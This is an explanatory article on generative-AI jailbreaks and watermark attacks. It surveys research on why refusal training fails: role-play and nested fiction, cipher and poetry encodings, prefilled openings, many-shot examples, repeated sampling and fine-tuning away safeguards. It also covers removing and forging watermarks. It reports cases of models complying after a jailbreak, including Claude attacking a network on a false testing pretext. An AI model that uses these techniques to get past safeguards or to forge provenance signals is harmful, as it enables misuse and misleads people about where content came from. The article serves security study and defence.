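# Jailbreaks and Fictitious Watermarks in Generative AI

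## What are a jailbreak and an AI watermark, and what is each meant to do?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. The best-known examples are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and video generators such as OpenAI's Sora. The companies that sell them rely on two kinds of protection. Safeguards are meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Marks of origin let people find out that an AI made a picture or an essay, and whose AI it was.

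A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. An AI watermark is a visible or hidden mark that ties a piece of content to the provider whose model produced it. Some people search for jailbreaks, and some remove watermarks. Others add a provider's watermark to content its model did not produce, so that a real photograph passes for a fake or the provider is blamed for the content.

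### How a model gets its safeguards

A language model first learns to predict the next word from a vast amount of text, much of it collected from the internet. It can then continue almost any kind of writing, including kinds its developer does not want. The developer trains it further on sample answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. This later stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

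Outside the model, providers can add safety classifiers, separate models that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. In *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026, Kumari reports that OpenAI is also developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals while it generates an answer and can interrupt it partway. The last layer is monitoring customers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), lists logging of user activity, identity checks and bans among the measures available to providers. It also warns that a classifier may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards, so three layers do not necessarily give three independent chances of catching an attack.

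### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Suppose a company trains a homework helper never to swear. A pupil asks it for a swear word, and it politely refuses. The pupil then asks for a scene in which a pirate stubs a toe, and the helper writes one in which the pirate says the word. This is a harmless example of a jailbreak. The pupil found a way of asking that the training had not covered, without breaking into a computer or changing the model. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Security*, compare jailbreaking to gaining root access on a smartphone, where owners free their own device from the manufacturer's restrictions.

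The harm a jailbreak can do depends on what the model was refusing to provide. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has published a first framework for grading jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. According to Kumari, it has four factors: what the jailbreak unlocks, how broad or powerful that capability is, how easily someone can use the technique, and how easily others could find it. The pirate example would score low on the first two, however easy the trick is.

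Researchers call a jailbreak universal when it works on most harmful requests in a domain with little or no change, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each request. Jailbreaks are usually measured by their attack success rate, a term used for two easily confused figures: the share of requests that get through at least once, and the share of all attempts that succeed. If a tester tries 100 harmful requests ten times each and every request gets through exactly once, the rate is 100% by request and 10% by attempt, and a headline could correctly report either figure.

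Prompt injection is a different attack from a jailbreak, though it exploits a related weakness. A chatbot that reads web pages or email receives them through the same channel as its instructions, so an outsider can plant instructions in them. Zhu and colleagues reproduce a mild case in which somebody hid a prompt in a website's content and Microsoft's Bing Chat began to answer in emojis after reading the page. NIST calls this hidden-text kind indirect prompt injection. The attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

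The terminology is not settled. An earlier NIST report treated jailbreaks as a subset of prompt injection, which the programmer Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. The 2025 edition classifies jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks", a broader category that covers anything the main user does to the model. A single attack can also combine prompt injection with a jailbreak, since text planted in a web page may use a jailbreak to make the model obey it.

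### Marks of origin

A provenance signal is anything attached to or hidden in content that shows where the content came from. The simplest is the visible watermark, a logo or line of text on an image or video. People can read it, copy it or crop it out without special tools.

An invisible watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a detector can find. An encoder adds the pattern by slightly changing an image or steering a language model's choice of words, and the detector (also called a decoder) looks for it later. Both use the watermark key, the secret that determines the pattern. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the idea with a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at an agreed place, instead of rolling a die. The moves still look random and the game is no better or worse, but someone who knows about pi can go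 through the list of moves afterwards and work out that the players probably used it. In Claude's case, the key and the few preceding words settle choices that a random number would otherwise settle, such as whether to describe a cold day as "overcast" or "grey".

Google puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, into the output of its own generators. *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (Richardson and Kohli, 2026) reports that SynthID had marked over 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. In July 2026, the watermark helped expose a fake picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. The picture had spread widely on social media before fact-checkers at Snopes found the watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The check would have found nothing if the hoaxer had used a generator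 that doesn't mark its output.

A C2PA manifest, publicly called Content Credentials, is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, made to the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The record travels with the file as metadata and leaves the picture itself unchanged. Altering the record breaks the signature, and a screenshot of the picture does not carry the record over. Google's Pixel 10 phone attaches credentials to ordinary photographs, so a manifest can identify a real picture as well as a generated one. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) add in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that a valid manifest does not prove that the content is true. It identifies the signer, but the viewer still has to decide whether to trust that signer.

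Fingerprinting identifies content without adding anything to it. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from the image or recording and compares it with a database of codes from known files. The "soft" hashes that Young and colleagues discuss stay the same under small edits, so they are useful for recognising a recompressed picture. However, two different pictures can share a code, so the report recommends that a person review possible matches.

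None of these methods can establish whether something is real, which is what most people want to know when they use them. A watermark in a text means that Claude was probably involved at some point, but according to Anthropic it cannot show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A missing watermark means even less, because the text may be too short, another company's model may have written it, or somebody may have rewritten it.

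### Who may run the detector

Young and colleagues sort watermarks by who can read them. Only a small group, such as the provider's own staff, can read a private watermark. For a restricted watermark, the provider licenses access to trusted parties, such as journalists or social media platforms. A public watermark has a detector that anybody can use, or is open source.

All three arrangements have been used. In December 2025 OpenAI described a private one to the radio station WBUR (2025), saying it kept "internal systems" for determining whether a video had come from Sora. Anthropic's text detector is restricted to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers and some other organisations, which can apply to use it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Google moved from restricted to public on 7 October 2026, when Kohli (2026), in *We're making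 it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a standalone site for checking files. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public*, the site covers images, video and audio from Google and from partners including OpenAI and Nvidia. Before then, anyone could already upload a picture to the Gemini chatbot and ask about it, and by May people had used that feature 50 million times.

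Providers have reason to hesitate before making a detector public, because an attacker who has one can keep changing a file and checking it until the result changes. Security researchers call this an oracle attack. Young and colleagues therefore want extra protection, such as several watermarks or unique keys, in place before a detector is released.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured how much access to a detector helps people attack text watermarks. On one well-known scheme, an attacker without a detector removed the mark from 90.1% of texts by having another model rephrase them. A detector that answered only yes or no raised that to 96.1%. Adding the mark to human-written answers was far harder, succeeding on 0.4% of texts without a detector and 1.1% with a yes-or-no detector. That rose to 78.6% when the detector gave a score for each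 token (a word or piece of a word). For text, then, yes-or-no answers help attackers little, but token scores make forging the mark much easier. The experiment does not settle the question for images, which Google's site is mostly meant to check.

### Removal, forgery and the fictitious watermark

Those figures concern two attacks with opposite aims. Watermark removal means altering marked content until the detector no longer finds the watermark, as a student might do to an essay or a propagandist to a video. Watermark forgery, also called spoofing, means making a detector find a provider's watermark in content the provider's model did not make. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes removal as erasing an identity and forgery as impersonating someone else's.

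A fictitious watermark is one that is present, or reported as present, though the source it names did not put it there. There are four kinds of fictitious watermark, and forgery is one way to produce one.

- Forged: an attacker works the hidden pattern into other content so that the provider's detector responds to it. The survey describes a method that needs only one marked image to copy from.
- Pasted: someone adds a visible logo with ordinary editing software. Annie Lab (2025), a fact-checking group, found the logo of Google's video generator Veo on a suspicious clip and refused to treat it as proof, because anybody can put such a logo on authentic footage.
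- Misread: the detector reports a watermark in content that has none, which is a false positive. The journalist Berg (2026) reported to Google that SynthID checks had flagged authentic photographs as AI-made after routine professional editing. That is one person's complaint, and it gives no idea of how often such a thing happens.
- Invented: a chatbot reports a watermark that no detector found. Lead Stories (2026), another fact-checking outlet, gave Gemini a generated picture of a robot and a real photograph of a colleague, and found that it confused the SynthID results within the same chat.

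It can be hard for users to tell a misread watermark from an invented one. When The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about an image the White House had posted of an activist's arrest, Gemini gave a clear answer at first and inconsistent ones later. Readers can't tell from those answers whether the detector gave inconsistent results or the chatbot misreported them.

A reversal attack makes real content look AI-made, or AI-made content look real. Either a fictitious watermark or a genuine one can make real content look AI-made. In an example from Young and colleagues, the attacker takes an authentic photograph and uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit. The tool correctly records that AI modified the picture. If a site then shows viewers only a short "AI" label, it discredits a real photograph even though every mark on the file is genuine.

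### What joins the two subjects

Refusal training, safety classifiers and watermark detectors do the same kind of work. Each takes an input and puts it on one side of a line, allowed or not allowed, marked or unmarked, and each puts some inputs on the wrong side. For ordinary use the rate of such errors is what counts, and a filter that lets through one bad request in ten thousand sounds like a good filter. An attacker does not draw requests at random, though. They can keep altering one until it lands among the errors, and one may be all they need. Jailbreaks and watermark removal both hunt for misses. Forgery hunts for false positives. (The likeness stops short of the pasted logo, which fools a person's eye, and of the invented watermark, which needs no attacker.)

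NIST lists watermarking among the measures for a designer who assumes that some attacks on the model will succeed. If harmful content gets out, a watermark may help people recognise and trace it. NIST cautions in the same passage that no watermarking technique is effective and robust in all circumstances.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, which makes it a much harder test than a fixed list of old attacks. An early-stage product, as the term is used here, is one that a company releases before anyone has tested its protections against adaptive attacks. OpenAI's Sora app looks like an example. It launched on 30 September 2025 with a visible logo on every video and content credentials in the file. Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) reported that tutorials on removing the logo were circulating on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week.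 Whatever testing OpenAI did before launch, the logo did not stop people who could see what they had to erase.

A product's age is a poor guide to whether it has left this stage. SynthID dates from 2023, but the site that lets everyone query it directly opened in October 2026. Products can also be tested more or less thoroughly. NIST notes that evaluations can underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck will find. It adds that a result describes a model at one moment and may change when somebody invents a new attack.

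## Why can a model trained to refuse be led to comply?

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it thousands of requests it should decline, and the model learns to decline similar ones, according to *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. The model retains most of what it learned earlier from the internet. A chatbot that declines to explain how to buy an illegal gun can often still produce the explanation, and a jailbreak only has to make that answer more likely than the refusal.

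*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) sorts jailbreaks by how the attacker presents the request and how they search for a version that works. The attacker can paraphrase the request, place it in a story or role, put it in a rigid format such as computer code, encode it in a cipher for the model to decode, or combine these methods. The search can be one careful try, many random ones, or a loop in which the model's answers guide the next attempt. This classification describes the techniques well but doesn't explain why they work. To explain that, it helps to look at what refusal training doesn't cover.

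### Helpfulness competes with refusal

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed the explanation that most later work starts from. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely clash in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a request in which refusing would mean ignoring an instruction or producing very odd text.

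Wei and colleagues' running example is a question about which tools would cut down a stop sign. GPT-4 refused the plain question but answered it when the prompt also told it to start its reply with a cheerful opening. The model follows that instruction because it looks harmless, and in ordinary writing a refusal rarely comes after a cheerful opening. To check that the wording mattered, the researchers replaced the opening with a plain greeting. GPT-4 answered seven of 32 harmful test requests with the original opening and two with the greeting. Another method, which gave the model rules that excluded the usual phrases of a refusal, worked on eight of the 32 requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules.

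Role-play and fiction use the same conflict. Playing a character is a normal request, and many stories include crimes, so a model that refused every dark scene would be a poor writing assistant. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* gives an idea of how often these strategies worked on consumer products in November 2024. It comes from Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against this sort of misuse. The team tested 17 apps by hand, with five prompts per strategy and five tries per prompt. Storytelling succeeded in 52.1% to 73.9% of attempts, depending on the kind of harm, and role-play in 48.5% to 69.9%. "Do anything now", a once-famous prompt that casts the model as a character without rules, succeeded in only 7.5% to 9.2%. Unit 42 thinks developers had trained their models against it.

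Wei and colleagues had seen the same thing a year earlier. Every role-play attack they tried failed on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play. The model even refused a harmless question presented in the same role-play format. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of their other attacks got it to answer. Training against a known jailbreak can block that jailbreak, but it seems to do less to resolve the conflict behind it.

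Two jailbreaks made public in April 2025 worked on most of the big chatbots with nearly the same wording. The first places one fictional scenario inside another. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), from the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for reports of security flaws, lists eight services as vulnerable to it: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The second starts by asking the model how it should *not* reply, and affected all of these except Meta AI. Different companies trained the models, so the common failure suggests a problem with the training method they share.

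The CERT Coordination Center rated the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" and reported that affected companies had changed their services to stop them. The only company statement it published came from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and denied that it was an architectural flaw. That may be right, but it isn't very reassuring if traditional jailbreaks result from the way all developers train their models.

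The weakness appears to survive in current models. The best recent check on published techniques is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026). It tested eight open-weight models (models whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download) on 264 harmful requests, first plainly worded and then wrapped in eleven known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. Role-play and templates formed one of the two strongest categories, and structured wrappers formed the other.

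The average obscures differences between the models. Unsafe answers rose by about 21 percentage points in the three smaller models, but three of the five large ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues can't tell whether these three are really robust or just tend to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Their automated judge is also unreliable. In calibration it flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe, about twice the benchmark's overall unsafe rate, so that error rate can't apply directly to the benchmark, and the absolute figures are rough. Still, role-play clearly works on some 2026 models, while well-known versions of it no longer have much effect on others.

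Some of the conflict is also a matter of policy. The New York Times article reports that researchers at the security firm LayerX got Claude to attack a computer network by claiming to be testing its defences. The loophole was still open weeks after LayerX reported it. Professional testers make the same request every day, and a model can't verify who is typing, so closing the loophole would stop them too.

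### Refusal covers less ground than ability

A model's pretraining covers rare languages, ciphers, data formats and poetry. Refusal training uses far fewer examples, most of them ordinary requests in plain prose. As a result, a model can understand some kinds of input that it has never learned to refuse, a problem Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation.

Wei and colleagues' clearest case was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read it, and answered 34% of the 32 harmful requests when they were encoded this way. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, answered 3%, but it hadn't learned to refuse the rest. In 91% of cases its output was unintelligible or irrelevant. The researchers concluded that making models bigger would not by itself fix the problem, because refusal training has to cover every new ability. Combining simple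 techniques was more effective, and the best combination worked on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3.

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea with verse. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending in a harmful instruction, and gave them to 25 models from nine providers. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems, while OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave none.

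Twenty handmade poems could be twenty lucky ones, so the researchers also had a language model turn 1,200 harmful requests from an MLCommons benchmark into verse. Each of the 25 models received every request once in prose and once as a poem. Three other models judged the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8.1% to 43.1%, with large differences between providers:

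| Provider | Unsafe answers, prose | Unsafe answers, verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

This table is hard to reconcile with the word "universal" in the paper's title, because one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer unsafe answers to the poems (0.6%) than to the prose (2.3%). The figures do support the claim that some providers' protections carry over to verse far better than others'. They don't establish whether refusal training is the reason, because the researchers used each provider's default safety settings, which may include filters outside the model.

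The study also has no control in which the requests were reworded as plain prose, so some of the effect may come from the rewording itself rather than the poetry. It counted an answer as unsafe if the model went along with the request, even if the answer contained nothing useful to a criminal. Bisconti told the New York Times that many styles besides poetry would work, which fits the theory but goes beyond what the study tested.

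Within the GPT-5 family, the smallest model gave unsafe responses to 1.5% of the poems, the mid-sized model to 3.7% and the largest to 6.1%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may miss the metaphor. If so, they are protected by failing to understand the request, as GPT-3.5 was with Base64. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading providers have since replaced them.

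Wei's prediction about ability has held up rather well. Complicated jailbreaks used to get attackers worse answers, because the model also had to handle a strange format. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks at Anthropic. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost only 7.7%.

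A model's abilities can also help defend it. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to recognise a disguised request. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found at OpenAI that longer reasoning pushed the success rate of many attacks towards zero, with important exceptions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers an explanation for the uneven results, reporting that extra reasoning helps most when the parts of an attack resemble the training data, and in models that were already robust. If that explanation is right, reasoning extends the coverage of refusal training most where that coverage was already broad.

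### The first words settle most of the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, observed that a refusal depends heavily on its opening words. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After such a start, the model usually goes on to refuse, since few texts apologise for declining and then comply.

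This is true even of a model that has had no refusal training. The untrained version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers supplied an apologetic opening and let it continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. Refusal training can therefore get a good score by changing only the first few words. In symbols, the chance of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

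If the first factor is close to zero, so is the product, even when the second is close to one. Qi and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models token by token over harmful answers and found they differed mostly at the beginning. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and when they supplied 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

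Training doesn't teach the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write sample answers don't start explaining a crime and then refuse. When the model learns from ratings of its own answers, it soon opens every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so it never writes the middle of a harmful answer or gets a bad rating for it.

Qi and colleagues tested this by training the model further on 256 of the missing examples, answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, mixed with ordinary material. The 42.1% fell to 2.8% and the 57.0% to 4.5%, with little loss of general quality. The improvement was smaller against attacks that append machine-optimised strings of characters, from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same requests. Shallow training therefore explains much of the weakness, but probably not all of it.

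The finding still holds for models newer than Llama-2. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard training method with a staged one on three models, measuring how strongly each method suppressed unsafe tokens. Between the 20th and 100th token of an answer, the standard method averaged 3.3 and the staged one 9.0. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found that every recent open-weight model they examined was vulnerable when the user wrote the first words of its answer. Hosted services can better defend against this because the provider decides whether users may write the start of an answer.

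A model's internal activity often signals that its answer is harmful, but in ordinary generation this signal doesn't reliably stop the model from continuing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this activity separates harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is easiest to read when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn.

### A long context can outweigh the training

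A more patient attacker can spread the work over a conversation. The attacker starts with a harmless question, then asks others that each go slightly further and refer back to what the model has already written. By the time the harmful request arrives, the model has cooperated for several pages, which probably affects it much as a supplied opening does.

Unit 42 tried two such multi-turn strategies. Their average success rates at getting unsafe content were 39.5% to 54.6%, against 20.7% to 28.3% for single messages. But the testers had picked the two multi-turn methods they considered strongest and compared them with six single-message methods, some of which barely worked. Storytelling in a single message did better than either multi-turn strategy. The MLCommons benchmark of October 2026 leaves out conversations, so it can't be used to update the comparison.

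The other way to use a long context is to fill it with examples. In many-shot jailbreaking the attacker writes a long fake dialogue in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, and puts the real request at the end. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied this in 2024. On Claude 2.0, five examples achieved nothing and 256 worked consistently. The improvement followed a formula:

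−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K

The left side measures how unlikely the harmful answer is, averaged over requests, and it reaches zero when the answer is certain. *C* sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α sets how quickly the left side falls as examples are added, and *K* sets a floor it cannot go below, however many examples there are. If *K* were zero and α were 0.5, for example, quadrupling the number of examples would halve the left side.

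Anil and colleagues found that refusal training raised *C* but left α roughly unchanged, even when the training material included many-shot attacks. In the illustration, if training doubles *C*, the attacker needs four times as many examples. That could be enough to protect a model with a short context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), but windows have grown from the length of an essay to that of several novels.

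α is hard to change, apparently because it reflects a useful ability. Models also learn harmless tasks from examples in the prompt, and they improve along the same kind of curve. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* treats the attack as a special case of this in-context learning. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) used training to suppress a behaviour in small models, then brought it back with examples at about the point their equations predicted. If they are right, removing the weakness completely might also make a model worse at following examples.

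Simpler measures can still help. A warning placed before and after the prompt cut the success rate of one 205-example attack from 61% to 2%, though Anil and colleagues didn't measure its effect on ordinary use. They also note that the basic attack needed programming access, because consumer chat sites didn't let users insert a fake history. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same kind of curve in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, but that is a small open model, so the result is weak evidence of how today's largest models would do. In 2024, the larger models in the Claude 2.0 family were more vulnerable than the smaller ones, needing fewer examples before they complied.

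### A failed attempt can be repeated

Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so they can refuse a request one time and answer it the next. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts therefore has about an 87% chance of failing at least once in 200 attempts (1 − 0.99^200).

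Real attempts aren't independent, mainly because requests differ in difficulty. If one of ten harmful requests has a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other nine have none, the average is still 1%. But 200 attempts at each request will almost certainly get an answer to the first and never to the others, so 10% of the requests succeed, rather than the 87% expected if every attempt had an independent 1% chance. Earlier attempts can also change the odds of later ones. An attacker may learn from each refusal and become more likely to succeed, or the provider may notice repeated refusals and close the account.

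Real data fall between the two extremes. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that success rose predictably with the number of attempts, *N*, across many models. The rise was close to the curve −log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*), where ASR is the share of requests for which the attack succeeded. This rise is slower than the coin-tossing formula predicts, because in that formula the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially.

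*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines why such a curve arises. If each attempt at a request has a fixed chance *p* of succeeding, the probability that all *N* attempts fail is about *e*^(−*pN*), which falls exponentially as *N* grows. Across many requests, the easy ones succeed early, and the remaining failures come mostly from the hard ones. If enough requests have a very small *p*, the average failure rate falls only as a power of *N*.

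*Escaping Alignment* (2026) supports this with 10,000 altered versions of each harmful prompt. The pooled results followed the slow curve until only the hardest prompt still mattered, and then the failure rate began to fall exponentially, as it would for a single request. The 2024 pattern therefore still appears in 2026 work, but it describes a collection of requests and doesn't mean that the model will comply with every request after a reasonable number of tries.

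Shallow refusal makes repeated attempts more likely to succeed, because one unlucky opening word can be enough to start a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues varied how Llama-2-7B-Chat picked its words and got harmful answers to 54.9% of their test requests. After the training with interrupted answers, the rate fell to 11.3%.

### Images going in and coming out

Many chatbots now accept images, and the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies both of Wei's explanations to them. Refusal training may not have covered a harmful request that arrives partly as an image, even if the model would refuse the same request in words. Images also give an automated search more options, because a program can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see, while a reader would notice a changed word.

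Models that take images are also vulnerable to repeated examples. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) fitted a formula to some attacks on these models, and the formula accurately predicted how often other attacks would succeed. Its variables include the number of harmful examples in the prompt and their share of all the examples.

Image *generators* that only draw can't refuse in words. Their providers typically filter requests and check finished pictures, and may also leave certain material out of the training data. If a chatbot passes requests to the generator, the chatbot can refuse too. Coverage is uneven here as well, because someone can describe a scene without using any of the words a filter looks for, and the generator may still draw it. Randomness matters at least as much as it does for text, since many generators start from random noise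 and produce a new picture each time. The weakness involving a reply's first words doesn't apply to generators that refine the whole picture at once.

### Downloaded weights can be retrained

The attacks described so far involve only writing inputs, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights can change the model itself. This isn't strictly a jailbreak, but it has the same result. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The share of test requests that got a harmful answer rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two small updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The updates had the most effect on the first few tokens of the model's answers, which is also where the developer's safety training had most of its effect, so they quickly undid that training.

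Training can even weaken a model's refusals by accident. Training the same model to summarise conversations, with nothing harmful in the material, raised its rate to 23.4%. The rate for Google's Gemma barely changed, from 1.8% to 2.0%, so the side effect depends on the model.

Qi and colleagues also found a partial remedy, a training rule that keeps the first few tokens of the model's answers close to its original behaviour. After training on the harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 4.6% of test prompts with the rule and 88.9% without it. A company can impose the rule on customers who adapt a model on its servers, but not on someone who trains their own copy with their own program. That person can also switch off any filters that came with the model.

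Removing refusal training has become easier since that experiment. According to the New York Times article, a freely available tool now strips it from open models with very little effort. Noam Schwartz, who runs the security company Alice, told the newspaper that this was very complicated a year earlier and could now be done from a phone.

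## How hard is it to jailbreak the leading models today?

The difficulty depends on the model, what the attacker wants from it, and how much skill and time the attacker has. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, needed about $58 to find a reusable jailbreak for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, and found none for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models with their developers' cooperation, had just jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of its testing. Both results can be right because the two groups used different methods and had different help.

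### What counts as a success

In May 2024 UK AISI tried basic jailbreaks on four widely used chatbots and got harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. The testers ran each attack five times. If one success was enough to count, a model that answered harmfully on only 37% of independent tries would still score 90%. The figure also doesn't measure how long the attacks took to devise or whether the answers would have helped anyone.

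MLCommons, the consortium behind the October 2026 benchmark of open-weight models, uses the "Resilience Gap" as its main measure. MLCommons introduced it in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* as the difference between how safely a model behaves with and without a jailbreak. This isolates the effect of the attack, but a model with a small gap can still be dangerous if it answers many harmful requests without a jailbreak.

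One answer is rarely enough for serious misuse, as OpenAI points out in its system card (a published safety report) for GPT-5.6, dated 9 July 2026. A worthwhile cyberattack with an AI agent takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for every turn is likely to be blocked at some point. If a jailbreak worked on 95% of turns and a single block ended the attack, the attacker would complete a 100-turn attack about 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). Real attackers can retry a blocked step, so they would do better than that, but a success rate measured on single answers can still greatly overstate what they could do in a long task.

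This is why people who test for dangerous uses look for universal jailbreaks, though their standards differ. *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's technical report (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), requires a jailbreak to work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. OpenAI's private testers start with a handful of requests and then try the promising attacks on long hacking tasks. UK AISI describes its universal jailbreaks as extracting answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, which is a demanding standard.

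The Frontier Model Forum's severity framework also goes beyond the success rate, grading both what a jailbreak unlocks and how easily people can find and use it. Published tests mostly cover only part of that. FAR.AI's dollar figures cover finding a jailbreak, and tests of how well a jailbroken model performs cover what the jailbreak unlocks. Anyone who wants an overall grade has to combine results from different testers, often on different models. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the research group GovAI, states that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them between models.

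### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A jailbreak that badly degrades a model's performance isn't much use for building a weapon. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax, and for a few years defenders could hope that it would help protect against misuse. A May 2026 Anthropic study by Zhu and colleagues is the best evidence that they no longer can. It found that jailbreaks reduced Haiku 4.5's performance by a third but Opus 4.6's by only 7.7%.

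Zhu and colleagues took 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, British and American government testers, and published papers. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks, with and without each jailbreak. The researchers tried ten ways of asking (such as requesting a step-by-step explanation first) and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would. The losses of 33.1% and 7.7% are shares of each model's normal score. In percentage points, Haiku 4.5 lost 20.4 on average and Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.1.

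Much of the difference came from decoding. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, which left Haiku unable to reason about the questions. With jailbreaks that relied on role-play or planted instructions, every model above Haiku lost less than 10% of its performance. Longer jailbreaks generally reduced performance more than short ones.

The drop in performance also depended on the task. Across all the models, performance fell by 12.0% on a biology test that relies mostly on recall and by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that require reasoning. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because they used only five benchmarks. In a preliminary experiment on a long agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40%. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate the damage,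 since a model can guess some answers correctly and one mistake doesn't affect the other questions.

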